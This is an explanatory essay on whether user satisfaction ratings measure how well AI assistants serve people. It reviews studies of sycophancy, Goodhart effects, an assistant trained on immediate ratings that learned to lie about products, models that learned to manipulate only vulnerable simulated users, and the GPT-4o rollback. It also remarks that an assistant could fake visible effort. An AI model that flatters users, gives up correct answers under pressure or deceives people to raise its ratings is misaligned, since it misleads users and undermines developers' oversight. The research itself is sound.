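Cremonesi and colleagues also ran their own experiments on the effect of extra work. They asked 60 people to rate either 5 or 10 films and told them that the recommendations would be based on those ratings. Everyone then received the same list of five popular films. People who had rated 10 films found the recommendations no more relevant than people who had rated 5, and they were less satisfied overall. The difference in satisfaction met only a lenient statistical standard (*p* < 0.1), but it runs opposite to the IKEA effect, under which the longer task would have raised the score. The weight on a user's own effort in the weighted-sum model of a satisfaction score may therefore be negative for some tasks.

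With a system that really learns, extra ratings have a benefit as well as a cost. Cremonesi and colleagues first measured the benefit in a simulation with old Netflix data. They hid a film that a user had given five stars, mixed it with 1,000 films the user had not rated, and checked whether the system put it among its top five recommendations. The share of successes, called recall, followed the curve

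recall = *a*(1 − e^(−*bl*))

where *l* is the number of ratings the user has given, *a* is the highest recall the method can reach, and *b* is how quickly it gets there. For the most accurate of the three methods, *a* was 0.2281 and *b* was 0.1275. Putting these values into the formula gives a recall of about 11 per cent after 5 ratings, 16 per cent after 10 and 21 per cent after 20.

Cremonesi and colleagues then asked 900 people for 5, 10 or 20 ratings and gave them personalised recommendations from either this method or a simpler one. With both methods, people thought the recommendations were most relevant after 10 ratings. Overall satisfaction was about the same whether people had given 5, 10 or 20. The researchers suggest that the extra work of rating offset the benefit of better recommendations. If so, a developer who looked only at satisfaction would have missed an improvement in the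 learned objective.

Perceived relevance was lower with 20 ratings than with 10, although the simulation suggests that the better method was still improving. Tired users may have become harder to please. But different teams of students collected the ratings for the three task lengths, which weakens the comparison because the experiments with video players in Bangalore showed that the person asking can affect the answer.

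People's view of the burden also depends on what they get for it and how hard the system seems to be working. Tsekouras and Li (2015), in *The Dual Role of Perceived Effort in Personalized Recommendations*, found that users who felt they had made more effort thought less of a recommender, but less so when the recommender also seemed to be making an effort. An assistant could exploit this by displaying a message saying it is searching thousands of listings. Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2012), in *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation*, found that people generally preferred easier ways of stating their preferences, but would accept more work if it let them express themselves more fully.

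Some of the most useful questions may be among those users like least. Pommeranz and colleagues describe a study in which people had to say which of two features mattered more to them, instead of rating each feature separately. The participants found this harder and thought the system less accurate, though its advice was not necessarily worse. Asking the tenant to choose between a quiet, dark flat and a bright, noisy one would correct the assistant's weights, but it forces the same kind of trade-off, so it could improve the fit and still lower the score.

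Users are also poor judges of how much a system can learn from their answers. Schnabel, Ramos and Amershi (2020), in *Who doesn't like dinosaurs?*, gave 518 people one of four short questionnaires, then asked them to bookmark articles and images they liked. Software used the questionnaire answers to predict the bookmarks. The last column scores its predictions from 0 to 1, counting both missed bookmarks and false alarms as errors:

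| Questionnaire | Median time | How informative users thought it was (1–7) | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality test | 29 seconds | 3.29 | 0.26 |
| Choosing favourite topics | 16 seconds | 4.64 | 0.30 |
| Rating sample items | 55 seconds | 4.51 | 0.30 |
| Qualities, activities, inspirations and goals | 38 seconds | 3.92 | 0.34 |

Users correctly judged the personality test to be the least informative method. But they trusted choosing topics and rating items more than the questionnaire that gave the best predictions. The slowest method predicted no better than the fastest. Schnabel and colleagues suggest that people trusted the methods they already knew from other websites.

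### When the questions change what a person wants

So far the tenant has had fixed weights, which the assistant has to discover. Real people often have no such weights. Pommeranz and colleagues review research on *constructed preferences*, which finds that people often work out what they want when someone asks them, so the form of the question affects the answer. People give more weight to the most important feature when they choose between two options than when they adjust one option until it is as good as the other. They may also stick too closely to the first number they see, or react differently when a choice is described as a loss instead of a gain.

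Making a choice can change a person's preferences. Pommeranz and colleagues describe experiments in which people making a decision came to care more about the features of the option they chose and less about those of the option they rejected. A tenant who narrowly picks a bright flat may care more about light the next day.

This could bring the tenant's weights closer to the assistant's even if the assistant learns nothing. Suppose that after weeks of questions about windows and sunshine, the tenant's weights become 0.35 for quiet, 0.3 for commute and 0.35 for light, while the assistant's stay the same. The earlier flat, with marks of 9, 6 and 3 for these features, scored 7.5 with the tenant's old weights and 4.5 with the assistant's. It scores 6.0 with the tenant's new weights, so the gap halves from 3 points to 1.5. A satisfaction survey would then partly measure how far the tenant's preferences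 had shifted toward the assistant's.

Whether that counts as an error depends partly on what the developers claim. If they claim the assistant learned what the tenant originally wanted, the shift in the tenant's wishes makes it look more successful than it was, even if the tenant had good reasons to change. If they claim only that the assistant now serves the tenant well, the tenant's present wishes are the right standard, provided the tenant would stand by them.

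A change in a tenant's preferences is easier to defend when it comes from something they have learned or thought through. Someone who has never lived in a dark flat may visit one, dislike it and decide that light matters. Pommeranz and colleagues found that people liked exploring how their interests related to their preferences and to the possible outcomes. The Americans who edited their values cards with a chatbot may have done something similar. If so, they were approving values that the interview had helped them form. A tenant who had no view about light was not wrong about it, and a good question may help them form a view.

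The change is harder to defend if it depends on arbitrary details of the questioning, such as which feature came first. Suppose one version of the assistant asks about light first and another asks about quiet first, and similar tenants end up wanting bright flats after using one and quiet flats after using the other. Both versions could earn a 7, even though the order of the questions had strongly influenced what their users wanted. Developers could detect a shift by comparing some choices tenants make before the questions with choices they make afterwards. They would still need to ask the tenants why they changed their minds, and whether they kept their new preference after learning how the questions had influenced it.

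## Does agreeing with users raise ratings without serving them better?

In the last example, the tenant's wishes moved towards the assistant's weights. An assistant can also change what it says to match the tenant's opinions without changing its weights, which is a form of sycophancy. In the three-week study by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, people felt better understood by an affirming chatbot that kept no memory of them, but the researchers did not check whether its advice was worse. Other experiments have compared ratings with accuracy, the quality of people's work and how they treat others afterwards.

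### Four ways to agree

Sycophancy takes several forms, and a system can show one without the others. If the tenant says that ground-floor flats are always noisy, the assistant may agree even though its listings suggest otherwise. If the tenant asks how to talk a partner into a longer commute, the assistant may accept the framing and help, without asking whether the partner has a point. It may praise the tenant's clumsy letter to a landlord. Or it may correctly say that the train takes 40 minutes, then abandon that answer when the tenant insists that it takes 25.

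In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured all four forms in four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The default version had no special instructions. Written instructions required the accuracy-first version to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change. The mildly sycophantic version was instructed to affirm the user before gently raising any concern, and the strongly sycophantic version to agree even when it knew better.

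On one set of questions with two possible answers, where a neutral model would match the user's stated opinion half the time, the accuracy-first version matched it 54.8 per cent of the time, the default 71.7 per cent and the strongly sycophantic version 89.5 per cent. The table gives results for the other forms, along with a test of general knowledge in which no user expressed a view:

| | Accuracy-first | Default | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
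|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the user's framing | 20.3% | 50.5% | 58.8% | 71.6% |
| Gave warmer feedback on work the user claimed to like | 65.2% | 94.7% | 91.6% | 90.4% |
| Right answer after repeated challenges | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Right answer with no pressure | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |

The feedback row compares two responses to the same piece of work, one written after the user said "I really like" it and one written without that remark. It excludes ties, so 50 per cent would mean the remark made no difference.

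The bottom row shows that the four versions had about the same knowledge, but they differed in how often they kept to it under pressure. In the pressure test, the strongly sycophantic version changed its answer within the first two turns on 86 per cent of the questions, compared with 29 per cent for the accuracy-first version.

The default would rank as the most sycophantic of the four in a test for praise alone, but second best in a test for dropped answers alone. Models also differ in how far they give way. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of seven models in which a user kept repeating the same false statement. Depending on the model, between 0.08 and 12.3 per cent of responses affirmed it, and some models alternated between accepting and rejecting it.

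### Advice about a quarrel

Naveed and Fain report that *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) found human preference data can favour answers that agree with the user even when they are no more truthful. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how such agreement affects users.

They began with r/AmITheAsshole, an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They took 2,000 posts in which forum members had voted that the writer was at fault and gave them to 11 widely used models. On average, the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51 per cent of cases.

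Three experiments with 2,405 people followed. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes, again with the forum against them, and read a reply that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like, and the second varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an endorsing or a disapproving chatbot, for eight turns each. The table shows how much the endorsing replies changed people's answers, in points on a 7-point scale:

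| Experiment | Quality of the response | Likely to use it again | "I was in the right" | Willing to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | +0.64 | +0.83 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, label varied | +0.90 | +0.96 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +0.46 | +0.61 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the quality of the endorsing replies about 9 per cent higher in the live chat and the first experiment, and about 15 per cent higher in the second experiment. They also had more trust in the endorsing system's ability and honesty. Those who chatted with it about their own conflict became about 10 per cent less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour. In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote a message to the other person. Three quarters of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted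 fault, compared with half of those who had read an endorsing one.

Whether the endorsing replies served people worse depends on who was at fault. The imagined disputes can be judged against the forum's verdict, although that is only the opinion of one online community. The real conflicts have no such outside standard. Some of those 800 people may have done nothing wrong, and a chatbot that told them so would have been right. The ratings don't show who was at fault, because people preferred endorsement even in the disputes where the forum had voted against them.

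The experiments also don't show whether endorsement raised the ratings or disapproval lowered them. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version because, they explain, people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the 9 per cent difference may come from people giving lower ratings because they disliked being told off by a chatbot. Tone is a less likely explanation. The warmer style had no significant effect on quality ratings in the first experiment, and people preferred the endorsing reply in either style.

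Asking users whether the system was impartial would not have exposed the problem. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* reports that participants in these experiments rated the endorsing and disapproving systems as equally objective. Perceptions seem to be more lopsided in political conversations. In experiments covered by PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, people who discussed subjects such as gun control and abortion saw chatbots that took their side as unbiased and those that opposed them as highly biased.

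### An accurate assistant with lower marks

The benchmark results in the table came from automated tests, so Naveed and Fain also tested the four versions of their model with people. Two hundred Americans each used one version to discuss three contested proposals, which were stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. After each discussion, they rated the statement "Overall, I am satisfied with this conversation" from 1 to 5.

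The accuracy-first version averaged 3.76 and the default 4.41. For trust, the averages were 3.73 and 4.26. After adjusting for the topic and for people's initial opinions, the accuracy-first version came out behind all three of the others:

| Compared with | Shortfall in respect | Shortfall in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 0.81 | 0.52 |

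The other three did not differ significantly from one another. Under pressure, the strongly sycophantic version had been far less accurate than the default, yet people were about equally satisfied with both. A developer with only the satisfaction scores would have had no reason to prefer either, and would have ranked the most accurate version last.

This mismatch is striking, but the raters were not the users who applied the pressure. The accuracy figures come from factual questions in an automated test, while the ratings come from discussions of policies on which reasonable people disagree. The raters never saw the assistant abandon a correct answer, and they might have rated it lower if they had, especially if they knew the answer. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they cannot tell whether users would prefer less accurate responses within a single task.

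They also acknowledge that their instructions changed the system's manner as well as how much it agreed. The accuracy-first version was told to push back directly, skip unnecessary praise and stop once it had made its point, while the sycophantic versions were told to be warm. Users may have disliked its bluntness more than its disagreement. The shortfall was largest for respect, which would fit that explanation, but being contradicted can feel disrespectful even when it is done politely. The experiment by Cheng and colleagues that varied tone separately suggests that manner is not the whole explanation, at least for advice about quarrels.

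The discussions had little effect on people's opinions. Participants changed their rating of the proposal in about 37 per cent of discussions, with no clear difference between versions. They became less confident in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6 per cent of those with the default, although the overall difference between the four versions narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. Losing confidence could be a good result for someone who had met a strong argument for the first time, but it is probably unpleasant and may have lowered the satisfaction score.

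### Feedback on an email

A second group of 198 people did a task whose result could be graded. Each wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They wrote a first draft alone, got feedback at least twice from one of the four versions of the assistant, and revised the email themselves, since the assistant could not write it for them. Another language model then graded the drafts from 0 to 5 without being told which version had given the feedback or whether a draft was the first or the last.

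| Feedback from | Average gain in quality | Average words added |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 0.34 | 14.7 |
| Default | 0.29 | 8.9 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 0.32 | 6.7 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 0.24 | 8.8 |

After Naveed and Fain controlled for the first drafts, the final emails were of about the same quality whichever version gave the feedback. People who got feedback from the accuracy-first version added more words than those who got it from the mildly sycophantic one, but their emails were not detectably better.

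This weakens the claim that agreeable assistants serve people worse. For these emails, the strongly sycophantic version seems to have helped about as much as the others, perhaps partly because every version had to comment on grammar, tone and missing information, and users can act on such comments even when they come with praise. The tasks were also easy for many participants, almost two thirds of whom described their written English as advanced. The margins of error allow for a difference of up to about 0.2 points between the default and any other version, so a bigger study with harder writing tasks might find one.

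However, this result does not support using the satisfaction score to measure usefulness. If the four versions were equally useful, their scores on a measure of usefulness should have been equal, but people in the discussions rated one version well below the rest. Naveed and Fain report ratings only from the discussions, so we don't know whether the writers would have done the same.

### When flattery stops working

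The strongly sycophantic version of the assistant did not beat the default, so ratings do not simply rise with agreement. Yu and Rau (2026) examined the full range of agreement more closely in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*. They described conflicts at work and in private life and had a language model reply at five levels: critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic. An affirmative reply supports the user politely and within limits, while a hyper-sycophantic one glorifies the user's point of view.

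About a thousand people read descriptions of conflicts, each with an AI's reply, and rated the replies from 1 to 7. Trust in the AI and belief in its competence were higher for neutral or affirmative replies than for critical ones, but fell for the two sycophantic levels, especially in conflicts at work. Perceived warmth also usually peaked at the affirmative level, but in conflicts within personal relationships it rose again when the flattery became extreme.

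Yu and Rau did not ask about satisfaction, so it may not follow the same curve. Their participants also read about conflicts assigned to them. Someone in a real quarrel may want more praise, and people who rate several replies in a row can more easily notice when one is overdone.

The finding is compatible with the higher ratings for endorsing replies in the experiments on quarrels. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval, so they could show that people preferred endorsement, but not whether they would have preferred something in between. Their endorsing replies were also quite restrained. In the live conversations, the chatbot treated the user's actions as reasonable but did not gush about them.

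The way a system agrees may matter as much as how often. In an experiment with 224 people, Sun and Wang (2025) varied whether a chatbot complimented users or stayed neutral, and whether it kept its opinion or moved towards theirs. Participants viewed the chatbot less favourably when it both complimented them and moved towards their opinion. Users may be more suspicious of a system that flatters them while adopting their view than of one that adopts it without flattery. If so, sycophancy would raise ratings most reliably when users are least likely to notice it.

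The weighted-sum model of a satisfaction score gave agreement a single weight, *c*. These results suggest that *c* is positive when a system moves from criticism to moderate support, close to zero as agreement increases further, and perhaps negative once the flattery becomes obvious. A developer who tests a slightly more agreeable assistant and finds no rise in satisfaction cannot conclude that agreement has no influence on the score, because the existing version may already be agreeable enough to get most of the possible increase in ratings.

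Hall and Hart found evidence that agreeing with users raises ratings without serving them better, in a study published online in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. Lee (2026) describes the experiment in a Korean article, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"). Each of 438 participants picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One affirmed their thinking, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its ordinary settings.

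People liked the affirming chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. People who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. The ordinary chatbot had about the same effects as the affirming one on liking, enjoyment and depth of thought.

The researchers take the longer messages as a sign that people were thinking harder. That is plausible, but people whose views are challenged also have more to say in their defence, and people can feel they have learned something when they haven't. Even so, the answers show how much ratings depend on the question asked. The affirming chatbot would have won if a company had asked these people whether they enjoyed the conversation, but the challenging one might have won if it had asked what they got out of it.

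### Telling users about the flattery

Warning people that a system tends to agree with them might help them allow for it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this with 2,610 people, who each discussed a real conflict from their lives with the same sycophantic chatbot. Some saw no banner, while the others saw one of three messages in a banner above the chat throughout the conversation. The mildest message said only that the chatbot was an AI. The second added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third also said that this harms relationships and well-being.

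The mildest message had no detectable effect. The other two made people trust the chatbot slightly less, see it as slightly less objective and feel less inclined to return to it. The largest of these effects was on trust in its honesty (Cohen's *d* = −0.18). At that size, a randomly chosen person who saw no banner had about a 55 per cent chance of giving a higher rating than one who saw the warning. Only the harshest message clearly lowered ratings of response quality. None of the messages changed how much people felt understood, validated and cared for.

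The warnings also did not clearly change how sure people were after the conversation that they had been in the right, or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the warnings changed people's view of the system without reducing its influence on them.

The contrast is less sharp than that conclusion suggests. The two stronger warnings reduced people's belief that they were right by estimated *d*s of 0.08 and 0.09, not much less than their effect on perceived objectivity, 0.11. Only one of these effects was statistically significant, but the difference between them is small enough to be chance. The estimates for willingness to repair the relationship, +0.06 and −0.01, better support the claim that the warnings did little.

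The experiment's results make the ratings hard to use as evidence. The chatbot had the same instructions under every banner, yet its scores for trust and quality changed. A warning would not make the scores accurate again, because nobody knows how much each user corrects for sycophancy, or whether they would make the same correction when rating a system that was not sycophantic. Users' sense of being understood, which a developer might take as the best sign that the system had learned about them, did not change at all.

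Changing the system's behaviour may work better than changing what users know about it. In a Georgia Tech simulation reported by Lee, instructing the system not to simply agree cut the number of replies that went along with a user's delusions by 73.8 per cent. But the evidence from the accuracy-first assistant suggests that such a change could lower a company's satisfaction scores.

### Echoing the tenant

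A reasonable objection to applying all this to learned objectives is that the assistant ought to believe the tenant who says that quiet matters most. An assistant that accepts the statement and searches for quiet flats is learning, and it would be failing at its job if it argued with the tenant about matters of taste.

But people's remarks do not always match what they want overall, and many concern facts rather than taste, such as whether a flat is noisy, how long the journey takes and whether the rent is fair. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. If honest information is part of the tenant's objective, an assistant that abandons a correct answer to please the tenant serves that objective worse, even if the tenant is happier with the conversation.

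Suppose the tenant views the bright flat from the earlier comparison, which scored 3 for quiet and 9 for light, on a sunny Sunday and says it is perfect. The tenant's own weights give it only 4.5 out of 10. An assistant that had learned those weights would point out that the flat is on a bus route and that the tenant has turned down two others for that reason. An assistant with the weights for quiet and light swapped would score the flat at 7.5 and agree that it was perfect. An assistant with no weights at all, which only repeated the tenant's opinion in warmer words, would also agree.

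If the tenant filled in a satisfaction survey that afternoon, the last two assistants might get a 7. The first might get a 5, as the accuracy-first version did worse than the others in the policy discussions. The survey would then rank the only assistant with a good fit below one that was wrong about the tenant and one that had learned nothing.

The tenant's enthusiasm is still evidence that light may matter more to them than their earlier choices suggested. A good learner would give light a little more weight and look for brighter flats the following week. The echoing assistant changes only what it says, so if the tenant is delighted by how quiet the next flat is, the assistant will agree that quiet was always what mattered most.

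## What happens to the score once a system is trained to raise it?

If the company builds many versions of the flat-finding assistant and keeps the one with the highest satisfaction scores, it may accidentally choose one that echoes the tenant. Training on users' ratings has a similar effect, because each round makes highly rated behaviour more common, whatever the reason for the high ratings.

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes the usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

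### How selection spoils a good measure

Suppose a version's satisfaction score is the average of two marks out of 10. One is its fit. The other is its charm, which stands for everything else that pleases tenants, such as warmth and agreement. The engineers cannot fully control what they build, and their versions come in three kinds:

| Kind of version | Share of versions | Fit | Charm | Satisfaction score |
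|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well fitted | 49% | 8 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Poorly fitted | 49% | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Charming | 2% | 3 | 10 | 6.5 |

Across all versions, score and fit correlate at 0.91. A researcher who checked the score on a random sample would call it an excellent measure of fit. Now suppose the company builds several versions and releases the one with the highest score:

| Versions built | Chance of releasing a charming one | Average score of the released version | Average fit of the released version |
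|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 10% | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| 20 | 33% | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 87% | 6.4 | 3.7 |

Picking the highest-scoring of five versions helps, because it nearly always weeds out the poorly fitted ones. With 20 versions, most of that gain is gone. With 100, the company would do better to pick a version at random, even though the average score is higher than with five or 20. The tenants and the survey question are the same in every row. Charm always raised the score, but this hardly mattered while very charming versions were rare and nobody was searching for them.

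The example follows one in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), in which a text generator produces its worst answer only 2 per cent of the time, but that answer earns the highest reward. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) found a similar rise and fall in an experiment. When a learned scoring program picked the best of many attempts, the scores it gave kept rising, but real success peaked at around 512 attempts and fell to 0.10 out of 1 at 2,048. When the researchers instead picked attempts by running them to see whether they worked, success kept improving and reached 0.83.

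Selection does not always do this much damage. If the charming versions had a charm of 8 instead of 10, they would score 5.5, and a well-fitted version would beat them however many the company built. *On Goodhart's law* generalizes this by writing a measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the real goal and ξ is the discrepancy. If ξ follows a bell curve, which makes huge discrepancies extremely rare, the harm is slight. If huge discrepancies are common enough compared with huge values of G, the highest scores go with lower values of G. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also describes a benign case, in which the measure stops being informative at the top scores but the goal still rises to its maximum. To tell which case applies, a developer would need to know how extreme charm can get compared with fit, but an ordinary sample of versions contains few of the extreme cases that would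 show this.

The law also covers several mechanisms. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a coach who picks basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but a team chosen this way will play worse than the general trend suggests. The coach can allow for that by expecting less. Allowing for the error is harder when a search reaches unusual cases where the trend no longer holds, as happened with the charming versions.

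In other cases, the score rises with a feature that doesn't improve quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) suggests that informative answers may tend to be both longer and better. A system trained on ratings of such answers could learn to write longer answers without making them more informative.

A capable system might also manipulate the people who rate it. According to the 2022 paper, its models were too weak to do this. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2 per cent of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify those users and behave properly with everyone else. A developer who read a random sample of conversations would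 probably have missed the manipulation.

### A chatbot trained on first impressions

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when developers train a shopping assistant on ratings that customers give before they know how their purchase turned out. A customer needs a product with a certain feature and has three options. The assistant can see each product's features, but the customer has to ask about them.

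The researchers defined a customer's *true utility* by what the customer bought, if anything. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. In one scenario, the customer needs 8K resolution, and two of the three televisions on offer have it, at $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the cheaper one scores 1, and buying the other scores 0.77.

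Language models played the customers during training. After talking to two shops' chatbots, the simulated customer said which had given more satisfactory service, and the researchers trained the assistant towards the preferred behaviour. In the first method, the customer judged the service straight after the conversation. In the second, called *hindsight simulation*, a language model first simulated the outcome, such as whether the purchase had the required feature, and the customer then judged the service knowing that outcome.

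An immediate rating depends partly on what the customer expects from the purchase, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by lying. Lying cannot improve a hindsight rating in the same way, because the simulated outcome depends on the product and not on what the chatbot said about it.

Training on immediate feedback taught the assistant to lie. In the television scenario, it recommended the third set, at $1,010, and said it had 8K resolution, although the product data did not specify the resolution. The simulated customer bought it. The assistant trained with hindsight recommended the set at $1,438. As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction rose and utility fell. One model finished with an average rating of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, and an average utility of −0.71. The simulated customers were instructed to give the lowest mark for misleading information and the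 highest for accurate information, but they could not tell which they had received.

Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 people, half with each. Every participant got a shopping task with a fixed requirement, chose questions to ask the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Participants rated their satisfaction again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which the researchers used to measure regret.

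| Assistant trained on | Immediate rating | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The two assistants received equal first ratings. In the second rating, the assistant that did better on utility and regret scored more than a point higher.

How well immediate ratings predicted utility also differed between the two assistants. People who gave higher immediate ratings to the assistant trained on hindsight tended to have made better decisions (*p* = 0.0005), but there was no significant relationship for the other assistant (*p* = 0.47). If each calculation used all 100 people in the group, the correlations were about 0.34 and 0.07 in size. The first is much weaker than the "strong correlation" Liang and colleagues describe, and the second does not rule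 out a weak relationship.

This is still a serious problem for validation, because a developer could test the survey question on the second assistant, find that it predicted good decisions, and adopt it as a validated measure. The first assistant would then score equally high on the same question, although its customers' decisions were worse on average than buying nothing. As Cronbach and Meehl pointed out, researchers validate an inference, not a test. The inference from satisfaction to a good decision had some support for the second assistant, which was mostly truthful, but none for the first, which had learned to please customers before they knew the outcome.

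The experiment provides less evidence about whether either assistant had learned what a person wanted. The researchers assigned each participant's requirement, and the participant could ask about it directly. The first assistant failed by misdescribing the products, not by misunderstanding the customer. Assigning the requirements let the researchers calculate utility exactly, but people who had no real need for an 8K television may have cared less about the outcome than real buyers would, or rated it as they thought a disappointed customer should.

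Hindsight ratings can also miss problems. In one simulated conversation, the hindsight-trained assistant told a customer that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, when a $770 one also had them. The customer bought the $950 one. In the simulated outcome, the customer would have seen that it had the right racks, so they would have had no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of partial hindsight, in which the customer learns about the chosen product but not the alternatives. Similarly, a tenant may never find out about a quieter flat that the assistant left off the list.

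### Hearts and goodbyes

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a chatbot on real users' approval, measured by the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from Meta AI. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, but new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, and replies that were likely to get a heart also tended to score well for helpfulness.

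The researchers trained a model to predict hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot that nobody had trained to attract hearts, its predictions correlated 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. This high correlation validates the model only as a predictor of hearts. Han and colleagues found that it was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and warned that it would overweight positive tone if developers used it alone.

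They then trained three chatbots that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| High | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbots' goodbyes are a clear case of Goodhart's law. People often leave a heart to end a conversation warmly, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The trained chatbots said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In some conversations, the version with the highest weight on hearts repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

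The fall in helpfulness is harder to interpret. Hearts and helpfulness generally rose together, so their divergence under training looks like another case of the law. But Han and colleagues point out that a chatbot trained harder on one goal has less room to improve on the others, which would lower its helpfulness score even if hearts were a good measure of satisfaction. The helpfulness score also comes from another model, trained on expert annotators' preferences, and some users may have had good reasons to prefer the more cheerful chatbot.

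### The GPT-4o rollback

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Because the updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, OpenAI changed its instructions late on Sunday to limit the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

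OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback and commits OpenAI to giving more weight to long-term satisfaction. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

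Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had given it to a small number of users and compared it with the existing model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The results were good, as were those of most automated tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users who tried it seemed to like it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

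The user trial could not independently check the training. If training had taught the model to win approval by agreeing with people, that fault would have looked like an improvement in a test of approval. The expert testers were better placed to notice it because they also judged whether the behaviour seemed right.

The incident is still weaker evidence about thumbs data than a controlled experiment would be. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and did not report training the same model without the thumbs data. It described its diagnosis as an early assessment. It also still described the data as often useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. This fits the argument that low scores are better evidence than high ones.

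### Thumbs up in conversations that could mislead

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used data from Anthropic's assistant Claude to study what people approve of in ordinary use. They studied *situational disempowerment*, which they define as the extent to which a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not match their values. An assistant might cause it by confirming a false suspicion, declaring someone's partner "toxic", or writing a breakup message that the person sends unchanged.

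A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, the features of a conversation that could lead to one of these results. A language model rated each kind of potential in each conversation from none to severe. In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, the most common severe kind, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 per cent.

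Sharma and colleagues analysed a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave 79.8 per cent of these conversations a thumbs up. The rate was higher among conversations with moderate or severe levels of each of the three kinds of disempowerment potential, and this pattern was consistent across topics.

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user saying they regretted sending a message the assistant wrote. Approval was well below the overall rate when users had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that was not their own, but it was still above that rate when they had adopted a false belief.

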